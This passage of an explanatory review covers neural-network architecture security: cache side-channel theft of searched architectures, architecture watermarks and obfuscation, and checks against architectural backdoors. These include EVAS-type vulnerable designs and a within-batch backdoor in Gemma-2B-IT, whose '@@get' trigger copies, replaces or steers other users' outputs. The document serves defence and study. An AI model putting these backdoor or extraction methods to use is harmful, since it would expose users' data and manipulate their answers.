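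NASPY uses a neural network to translate the trace into a list of operations, much as speech recognition turns sound into words. Lou and colleagues measured its error by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct the list:

$$\text{error rate} = \frac{D(y', y)}{|y|}$$

*D* is the number of corrections, *y'* is the predicted list, *y* is the true list and |*y*| is its length. The better of two translation networks had an error rate of 3.2%, or about three corrections per hundred entries, and the other had 11.3%. The better network's error rate ranged from 2.1% to 3.8% on designs from three search methods, including DARTS. Adding 30% random noise to the traces raised it to 11.5%.

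Lou and colleagues say the attacker needs to know only that the victim's network came from a search. But they trained the translation network on 10,000 random designs built from a standard list of operations, so stealing a design from a search that uses other operations would probably require new training data.

| Attack | Access to the machine | Prior knowledge | What it recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
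| Hong and colleagues | A program on the same physical machine, sharing its cache and library code | The exact software version and, for the searched network, the search space | The full design |
| NASPY, remote version | A program on the same physical machine, sharing its cache and matrix library | That a search produced the network, plus a standard list of operations | The operations and their sizes, but not the wiring |
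| NASPY, local version | Physical access and equipment to monitor traffic between processor and memory | The same | The wiring as well |

The local version works out how the layers are connected by matching memory addresses. If one layer reads from an address that another has just written to, the two are connected. This worked on all six networks tested.

A thief may not need to know exactly how a searched network's operations are connected. Lou and colleagues took the operations from one such network, connected them at random in five different ways and trained the resulting networks. These reached 96.44% to 96.77% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 96.82% for the original, and none lost more than one percentage point on CIFAR-100.

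The value of the theft is less clear. In the same study, networks with random operations and random wiring averaged only 91.85% on CIFAR-10, which suggests that the stolen list of operations is valuable. But in Coalson and colleagues' tests, random designs from the DARTS search space came within about a third of a percentage point of DARTS, so a thief could do nearly as well by picking one of those designs at random. Search methods that need little computing power also reduce the incentive to steal. Theft makes more sense when a design took a lot of computing power to find, or when an attacker wants to fool one particular model.

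### Using a stolen design to prepare an attack

An attacker who knows a model's architecture can train a copy on public data or on the original model's outputs, then use the copy to develop evasion attacks, many of which may also fool the original. For example, an attacker could keep modifying a malicious program until a copy of a malware detector classified it as harmless, without alerting the real detector's owner.

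*NeurObfuscator* (Li, He and colleagues, 2021) cites an earlier attack, DeepSniffer, in which accurate knowledge of the architecture nearly tripled the success rate of evasion attacks. The EVAS retraining tests also suggest that a copy can be useful even if its weights differ from the original's.

However, Pang and colleagues copied a DARTS network through queries and found that the target's own architecture is not always the best choice for the copy. Many deployed networks also use public designs, so the attacker only has to identify which one.

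### Ownership marks in the architecture

Four of the five NASPY authors had already used cache traces to prove that someone had copied a design. In *Ownership Verification of DNN Architectures via Hardware Cache Side Channels* (2021), first titled *When NAS Meets Watermarking*, Lou, Guo and colleagues put the owner's mark in the cell itself. Before the search, the owner picks a chain of connections and assigns a random operation to each, and the search fills in the rest. Each operation in the chain needs the output of the one before, so a thief cannot hide the mark by reordering the operations.

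The owner checks a suspect model by recording a cache trace and looking for the marked operations in the right order. The mark survived further training, the removal of up to 90% of the weights, and the addition of useless operations.

Lou and colleagues recommend fixing four of a cell's eight connections and describe the loss of accuracy as negligible. On CIFAR-10, the worst marked design reached 96.16%, compared with 96.53% without a mark. That 0.37-point loss is about as large as the advantage DARTS had over random designs in Coalson and colleagues' tests. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 73.97% to 72.73%, though this comparison apparently used one marked and one unmarked network. Marking a design could therefore lose much of the accuracy gained by the search.

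The calculated chance that an innocent search would produce the same mark is less than 0.03%, but this assumes that all operations are equally likely, and repeated searches in the same study clearly favored some operations. None of 100 ordinary searches matched the mark, which is reassuring, but a sample of this size cannot rule out a false-match rate of up to about 3%.

The strongest evidence that the mark is hard to remove is that deleting just one marked operation lowered accuracy from 96.53% to between 55.62% and 93.38%. Lou and colleagues assume, however, that the thief lacks the data to retrain the altered network. This is reasonable for someone who has copied a trained model, but a thief who has only the architecture must have data to train it. That thief could replace or reorder a few operations before training and might lose little accuracy, though Lou and colleagues do not test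 this. They also exclude distillation, in which the thief trains a different architecture to imitate the model, because they consider the new design the thief's own property.

The owner must also be able to run a spy program on the same machine as the suspect model. That is possible if the thief distributes the model in encrypted form and the owner can run it on a machine they control. If the thief offers it only as an online service, the owner would have to run the spy program on the thief's server. Better protection against cache attacks would also make the mark harder to read. A signed record of origin avoids this problem, but it cannot be used to identify which architecture a closed service is using.

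### Disguising the architecture

Owners can also try to make the trace misleading. Hong and colleagues suggested padding the matrices, adding useless operations, shuffling the order of calculations or running decoy networks at the same time. They did not test these defences, and they expected that padding and decoys would not fool an attacker with traces from several runs.

Li and colleagues built a tool, NeurObfuscator, that changes how a network runs without changing its outputs. It can split one layer into several or add a layer that passes its input on unchanged, and an evolutionary search picks the combination that most confuses an attacker within a limit on running time. On ResNet-18, the attacker's reconstruction differed from the true design by 44 layer edits, while the network took only 2% longer to run.

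This disguise is partly reversible. In *NeuroUnlock*, Ahmadi, Alrahis and colleagues (2022) ran the public tool on 2,000 random networks and trained a translation model to recover the originals from the disguised versions. On 200 other networks, this cut the error in the recovered layer sequence by 52% on average. Evasion attacks prepared on the recovered designs had a success rate 51.7% higher on average than attacks prepared on the disguised ones. The attacker needs the disguising tool and privileged access to the machine with the GPU, which is much more access than an ordinary cloud customer has.

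Ahmadi and colleagues responded to their own attack with ReDLock, which chooses the changes at random so that there is less of a pattern to learn. By their measure, it resists NeuroUnlock 2.16 times as well. *DNN-Alias* (2023) instead makes all layers leave similar traces. In tests on 700 random networks, it prevented existing attacks from accurately recovering the original designs.

A disguise can also fail if the disguised architecture is itself a good design. *ObfuNAS* (Zhou, Ren and Xu, 2022) reports a network with 77.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 whose disguised version reached 93.02% when trained from scratch. The example is extreme, since few people would steal a network with 77.2% accuracy, but it shows that a disguised architecture can look very different from the original and still be worth stealing.

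Their method therefore searches for a disguised design that trains badly. It lowered the thief's accuracy by up to 2.6% but added 14% more computation each time the owner runs the model. The method assumes that the thief trains the disguised design exactly as extracted, so someone who recognised and removed the additions could avoid the loss. *Defense against ML-based Power Side-channel Attacks on DNN Accelerators with Adversarial Attacks* (2023) uses a similar idea against attackers who measure power consumption, searching for the worst-performing network to use as the decoy.

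Hardware that hides memory access offers stronger protection, but Ahmadi and colleagues report that one such method causes a delay of about ten times the normal running time.

### Current hardware and hosted services

No one seems to have published a test of either NAS attack on 2025 or 2026 hardware, or against a commercial hosted service. Hong and colleagues simulated a cloud setting on one machine with an Intel E3-1245 v6 processor and 2019 versions of the software. Their results show that the attack can work, but not how often it would succeed on a busy server today.

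It is also unclear whether the attack works when the network runs on a graphics processor (GPU). Hong and colleagues argue that it would, because the CPU calls the same library functions before handing work to a GPU, but they did not test this. A CPU often queues work for the GPU without waiting for it to finish, so the time between calls may reveal little about how long each layer takes, though the order of the operations might still leak.

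Recent research has mostly turned to other signals. *Energon* (2025) studies how transformers leak information through GPU power use and heat, and *Kraken* (2026) uses electromagnetic signals measured near the device and farther away. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey, warns that a shared GPU can reveal a network's layers when it switches between users, but illustrates this with a study from 2020. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) argues that extracting weights from power measurements is harder than people think. That conclusion may not extend to architectures, which contain far less information than the weights.

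The risk to a hosted model depends largely on whether strangers can run programs on the machine that holds it. A customer who can only send queries cannot carry out the cache attacks described here, and renting a whole machine would keep other tenants off it. Models that run on a customer's own device are more exposed because the customer has the physical access that NASPY's local version requires.

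## Checking an architecture before it is deployed

Someone who wants to use a published architecture can read its code, compare its graph with a trusted copy, attack the trained model, or examine how the search ran. A hidden branch is fairly easy to find in a small searched cell. The design that EVAS found is harder to detect because it contains only ordinary operations and its weakness appears only under attack.

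Childress and colleagues give the fullest list of checks and recommend combining several, but their figures are worth comparing with the original papers. They list EVAS twice and describe it as a hidden branch, though its design has none. They also credit Langford and colleagues with a 96.2% attack success rate after retraining on ImageNet, although that paper's main experiments used CIFAR-10 and reported 100% success.

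### Reading the code

Langford and colleagues tested human review in an in-person study of participants with varying experience in machine learning. In one part, participants who knew nothing about the backdoors chose between pairs of models. In the other, participants knew that a backdoor might be present and looked for suspicious components.

The participants identified the backdoors in 37% of cases. Childress and colleagues misreport this figure as the share of professional reviewers who noticed one. The detection rate may be lower in practice because an ordinary reviewer has no warning, although a company's own engineers may have more time and experience than the participants did.

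Participants preferred the backdoored model in 33% of comparisons. If they had to pick one from each pair, random choice would have given 50%, so something made them less likely to choose the backdoored versions. Langford and colleagues found that coding style influenced the choice more than the backdoor did, so an attacker who writes tidy code might get a backdoored model chosen more often.

Language models found the backdoors more often than people did. The study appeared in early 2024, and models have since become much better at reading code, so the test is worth repeating. Both people and models can still miss a backdoor, and they need to notice something odd to find one.

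Reviewers also need to read the code that passes data through the network, because the software's printed summary of the model can leave out some operations. Langford and colleagues built logic gates in that code from addition, subtraction and a function that returns a number's sign. The summary showed only the ordinary layers, because the gates have no trained weights and do not count as layers.

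### Comparing the graph with a reference

Static inspection uses the network's computational graph, which records every operation and connection, including those missing from the layer summary. Developers often export this graph in ONNX, an open file format. A program can then compare it with a graph from a source the deployer trusts and report any added, removed or changed operations. This would catch a branch inserted into a copy of a known design or added by a corrupted export tool.

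Comparing an architecture with a reference won't reveal the branch if the attacker designed the architecture, because the reference will contain the branch too. Harmless differences between public versions of a network can also cause false alarms. Compilers merge and rearrange operations for legitimate reasons, so someone comparing a compiled graph with the original has to distinguish these changes from an insertion.

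A searched cell allows a stricter check. Childress and colleagues suggest that whoever runs a search should list the permitted modules and reject any design that contains others. For a DARTS cell, a program could even rebuild the expected graph from the cell's description and check that the model's graph matches it exactly.

The rules need to cover where each operation may appear and what it may connect to, as well as which operations are allowed. A list of allowed operations alone would not exclude Langford and colleagues' gates, because they use basic arithmetic that any practical list would have to allow.

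According to *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, a backdoor's detector must read the image directly, so a program could also check for routes that carry the original image to a late layer without passing through trained weights. A standard cell network should have no such routes, but irregular networks may have them for harmless reasons. A backdoor split into several partial detectors would be harder to recognise.

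An EVAS-type design passes all of these checks. The one Pang and colleagues found uses only permitted operations, so its graph would match the reference exactly, and inspecting the graph would reveal nothing suspicious.

### What scanners have found

A model scanner looks for known suspicious patterns in large numbers of files. The security company Protect AI has run its Guardian scanner on models shared on the site Hugging Face. Childress and colleagues relay the company's report that, after six months, it had scanned 4.47 million model versions and found about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues across 51,700 models.

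These are a vendor's unconfirmed flags, and most are probably unrelated to architecture. The survey's introduction links all of them to suspicious parts of model graphs, but a later passage mentions only 57 suspect ONNX graphs. The other flags may concern problems such as malicious code in a model file.

Childress and colleagues also contradict themselves about whether the architectural finds are real backdoors. In one passage, they call the finds the first confirmed examples of backdoors inserted during export. In another, they call them suspicious and note that no public analysis has shown that anyone can trigger the hidden branches. The cautious description is better until someone demonstrates a working trigger.

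Pattern matching is also weak because the same logic can be built in many ways. Langford and colleagues searched for ways to build a NAND gate, a component from which any other logic can be made. With four operations, they found 1,067 exact constructions and 7,709 that were nearly exact. A scanner that recognises one version may miss thousands of others, so a scan that finds nothing is only weak evidence that the model is clean.

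### Retraining in-house

Retraining a model from scratch removes backdoors in its weights but not those in its architecture. Langford and colleagues assume a fairly careful victim who trains the model, tracks its accuracy, checks the code for obvious violations (such as a rule for one specific input), scans the saved model files and runs everything in isolation. They designed their backdoors to get past all of these precautions.

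Rebuilding the cell from its description is a stronger step because it also leaves out any detector in the publisher's code, but it does not remove an EVAS-type weakness.

### Looking for a trigger

Behavioural tests look for inputs that make the trained model misbehave, so they can work without access to its code. *DeBackdoor* (2025) covers the case of a developer who receives one finished model from a third party, can only run inputs through it, and has a small set of clean examples. The method searches for a trigger by adding candidates to the examples and checking the model's outputs. If it finds a trigger that works, the developer can declare the model backdoored.

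Childress and colleagues report near-perfect detection in experiments with several architectures and types of attack. The detectors that Langford and colleagues built would probably be much harder to find this way. They fire only on the exact pattern, so a nearly correct candidate produces no signal to guide the search.

Trying every candidate is possible only for simple triggers. A 3-by-3 patch of black and white pixels has 512 possible patterns and fits in 900 places on a CIFAR-10 image, which gives 460,800 combinations, few enough for a computer to test. If the patch is in colour, with 27 values that can each take any of 256 levels, there are about 10<sup>65</sup> possible patterns for each position.

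A search for one trigger that works on several images would also miss the input-specific triggers of EVAS.

### Attack tests against a baseline

Without looking for a particular trigger, a company can also measure how easy its model is to attack. The attack success rate means little on its own, because most networks with ordinary training are easy to fool. The company should therefore train several comparison networks on the same data with the same recipe and attack all of them. The attacks should take many steps, since one-step attacks can rank networks in the wrong order.

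The tests should include a trained trigger generator, because EVAS selects designs that are vulnerable to one. Pang and colleagues' settings are 25 passes through the data for the network that places the trigger and 10 for the one that draws it, so anyone who can train the model can probably run this test.

The EVAS design gives a rough idea of how large a gap in attack success to look for between an architecture and its close relatives. Attack success averages 59% across 31 close relatives of the EVAS design, with a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. The EVAS design reaches 81.5%, which is more than three standard deviations above that average.

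One of those relatives was almost as vulnerable, although the search had not selected it. The test would reasonably reject that design too, since a weak design is a poor choice even if nobody picked it on purpose. Smaller gaps are harder to interpret because repeated measurements of one design may differ by several points. The company should therefore train each network several times before drawing conclusions.

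The EVAS results suggest that these comparisons could serve as a screening test, but Pang and colleagues made them to demonstrate an attack. They did not test how often such a screen would catch a bad design or reject a good one. An attacker could also search for a design that is weak against a kind of attack the company does not try.

Another possible defence, based on the same data but untested, is to compute the EVAS score before training and reject any design that scores unusually low. But the score predicts attack success only roughly, and an attacker who knew the cut-off could look for a vulnerable design with an ordinary score.

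The other option is to change one operation before training. In Pang and colleagues' most vulnerable design, changing the size of any one convolution greatly reduced attack success and had little effect on clean accuracy. The changed design would still be about as vulnerable as ResNet18, which is easy to attack. The change might also fail if the attacker chose a cell for which similar cells were vulnerable too.

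### What formal verification can prove

Testing can find a bad input but cannot prove that none exists. Formal verification tools such as Reluplex and Marabou are designed to supply that proof. The user gives the tool a trained network, an example input and a limit on how much an attacker may change it. The tool either proves that no allowed change alters the network's answer or returns a change that does.

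Childress and colleagues put the practical limit for verification at roughly 10 million parameters, which excludes language models. The DARTS network for CIFAR-10 has 3.35 million parameters and is below that limit, but they warn that branching designs are harder to verify.

More seriously, the proof covers only small changes to the chosen examples. A patch that turns nine pixels black and white far exceeds a limit of a few brightness levels per pixel, so the proof could hold while the backdoor remained. The one-level trigger that Ma and colleagues used would fall within the limit, but the tool could detect it only if it checked an image on which the trigger works.

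Failing the check is also weak evidence of tampering. For a DARTS network with ordinary training, a verifier would find harmful changes to most images even if nobody had tampered with the design.

### Proving that users' data stay separate

Some properties are easier to prove because they depend on how data moves through the graph. One is that each user's answer should depend only on that user's request, even though servers often process many users' requests together in a batch to make better use of the hardware. Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025) studied this property in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*.

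The researchers first showed how a small change to the graph can break this separation. Their attacker alters the model before deployment, then sends it requests like any other user. The researchers demonstrated this on Gemma-2B-IT, a small language model from Google. The added operations sum some of the values that the model's first layer stores for the start of a prompt and compare the total with a secret constant. If the two match, the prompt begins with the attacker's trigger, for example "@@get".

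The trigger can start one of three attacks. "Get" copies another user's output to the attacker, and "Set" replaces another user's output with the attacker's. "Steer" changes the model's internal values to push another user's answer in a chosen direction, such as towards a refusal.

Together, Get and Set add 19 operations to a graph of more than 4,000 and 8 kilobytes to a 5.7-gigabyte model. Küchler and colleagues did not measure their success rates, because the operations copy data directly and always work once triggered. Their sample code looks for the trigger only in the first position of the batch and copies from the second. The attacker doesn't control how the server fills those positions, so targeting a particular person would be hard, but the attacker could still eavesdrop on whoever is in the second position.

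Steering is less predictable. The researchers tried it on three language models, injecting the change into different layers. With the best choice of layer, the models repeated the user's question in 88% to 100% of cases, compared with 5% to 8% normally. With a bad choice, Gemma repeated it only 7% of the time, but an attacker can try every layer in advance and keep the best. The repetition lets an attacker steal the user's input with Get, which can steal only outputs.

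To detect such changes, Küchler and colleagues built the Batch Isolation Checker. It gives each user a number and tracks which users could have influenced every value in the graph. Instead of keeping a full list, it stores only the lowest and highest user numbers. When an operation combines two values, the result gets

$$(a_1, b_1) \star (a_2, b_2) = \left(\min(a_1, a_2),\; \max(b_1, b_2)\right)$$

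where *a* is the lowest number and *b* the highest. (The full version also marks random values.) A model weight belongs to no user, so it starts with the pair (+∞, −∞), which has no effect on the result. Combining user 2's data, marked (2, 2), with a weight therefore gives (2, 2). Combining it with user 5's data gives (2, 5), and the unequal numbers reveal the mixing. Later operations cannot hide this, because the lowest number can only fall and the highest can only rise.

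The checker certifies a model if each user's output depends only on that user's data. In the Get attack, one operation chooses between the attacker's output and the victim's depending on the trigger. The checker treats both as possible sources, so the model fails even if nobody has guessed the trigger, which is a big advantage over behavioural testing.

Küchler and colleagues ran the checker on 1,680 ONNX files from Hugging Face. They proved 361 free of leakage between users and found leakage in 269. They could not establish either result for the other 1,050, about 63% of the total. Some models do not meet the analysis's requirements, such as fixed data sizes and a rule for every operation in the graph. Even the most complex models took less than 30 minutes to analyse.

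The 269 leaks were unintentional and came from an operation that converts numbers to 8 bits, using the smallest and largest values in the whole batch to set the scale. One user's extreme value can therefore change how the model rounds other users' data in the batch. Küchler and colleagues think this would be hard to exploit, but few people would have found it by reading the code.

The proof applies only to the input sizes checked, so a backdoor could still activate at another size unless the company checks every size it uses. It also holds only if the server and compiler are trustworthy, and it does not cover indirect leaks such as timing. Finally, it shows only that users' data stay separate. An EVAS-type design would pass, as would a hidden branch that misclassifies the attacker's own image, because neither moves data between users.

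### Signed records and repeated searches

Provenance checks trace a design's history. If a publisher digitally signs an architecture file, the deployer can confirm who signed it and that nobody has changed it since. The signature does not show that the signer is honest or that the design is safe, because an attacker can sign a bad design too.

Childress and colleagues propose that architecture search keep a log of each candidate's graph, random seed and score. Each entry would include a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so an altered entry would no longer match the fingerprint stored in the next. They present this as a direction for research, not a tested defence.

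A deployer who has the log, code and data could repeat the search and check whether it produces the same design. This is now practical for small networks, since a training-free search can take less than half an hour. The result would match exactly only if the deployer and whoever ran the original search both controlled all sources of randomness. Langford and colleagues managed this for training by fixing the seeds and turning off algorithms that give variable results, and the same approach should work for a search.

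Repeating the search would expose a branch that the search could not have produced. It would be less reliable against an EVAS-type design, because an attacker could privately find a weak design, run an ordinary search with many seeds, and publish the log of a run that produced that design. The deployer could prevent this by choosing a new seed, but would then be running its own search and have little need for the published design.

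The record also has to cover compilation, since a compiler can add a backdoor to a clean network. Childress and colleagues recommend reproducible builds, in which the same source always produces exactly the same file. Two parties can then compile the network separately and compare the results. A mismatch would reveal tampering on one side, but if both used the same corrupted compiler, the files would match. Checking the compiler with a second, independent one would reduce that risk.

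### Benchmarks and official guidance

TrojAI, a US government programme for testing backdoor detectors, would be a natural place to measure how well these checks work, but Childress and colleagues give conflicting accounts of it. They write in one passage that its fifteenth round, in 2024, included ONNX files with hidden branches, yet in their tables they describe the programme's coverage of architectural backdoors as minimal. They also write that its best detectors have been shown to work mainly on poisoned training data. Their account therefore gives no detection rate for architectural backdoors that a company could rely on.

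The 2025 survey reports a similar gap in official guidance. It interprets the EU's AI Act and the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, as covering documentation and provenance but not specifically requiring anyone to show that an architecture is intact. It also says that signed and reproducible builds could support ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems. The survey does not cover later guidance. A company that follows these documents may keep better records, but it would still have to choose its own technical checks.

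### A downloaded cell for intrusion detection

Suppose a company wants to detect intrusions in its network traffic and downloads a cell found by architecture search, along with code, trained weights and a claimed accuracy. The company first discards the weights and code and rebuilds the cell from its description. If the description includes an operation from outside the stated search space, the company rejects the design or finds out why the operation is there.

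Next, it uses its own traffic records to train the cell, a hand-designed network, and several variants of the cell that each have one operation changed. It runs long evasion attacks and a trained trigger generator against all of them. The attacks may change only what an intruder controls, such as packet timing, and the traffic must still do what the intruder wants. Without those limits, the test would count attacks that nobody could carry out.

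If the attacks succeed about 60% of the time against the comparison networks and 80% against the downloaded cell, the company should choose another design. If they succeed 62% of the time against the cell, the cell is not unusually weak, but that rate is still alarming for a security product. The company would need adversarial training or some other protection before using any of these networks.

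Finally, it exports the chosen network, compares the graph with its own reference, and has two teams compile it with independently checked tools. The table shows which threats each check should catch. The entries are inferred from how the checks and attacks work, except for the figures from published tests.

| Check | Hidden branch in the published code | Branch added by a compiler | EVAS-type design |
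|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | Sometimes (37% of cases in the user study) | No, because the source code is clean | No |
| Comparing graphs | Yes, if the reference is clean | Only if the comparison covers the compiled version | No |
| Permitted operations and connections | Yes for a simple cell, less reliably for an irregular network | Only if the check covers the compiled version | No |
| Model scanner | Only if it knows the pattern | Only if it knows the pattern and scans the compiled version | No |
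| Retraining with the published code | No | No | No, though attack success on CIFAR-10 fell from 81.5% to 64.6% |
| Rebuilding from the description | Yes, by leaving the branch out | No | No |
| Searching for a trigger | Only if the search finds the exact trigger | The same, and only if the test uses the compiled model | No, if it looks for one trigger that works on many inputs |
| Attack tests against a baseline | Unlikely with an exact trigger | Unlikely with an exact trigger | Probably, if the tests include a trained generator |
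| Formal verification of small changes | Only if the trigger is within the limit | No, if the proof covers only the source graph | It may find weak inputs, but so it would in an ordinary network |
| Batch Isolation Checker | Only if the branch mixes users' data | No, because it assumes an honest compiler | No |
| Signature on the published file | Only if someone added the branch after signing | No | No |
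| Repeating the search | Yes, if the search could not have produced the branch | No | Perhaps, but the attacker may have chosen the seed |
| Independent builds | No | Yes, if at least one compiler is clean | No |
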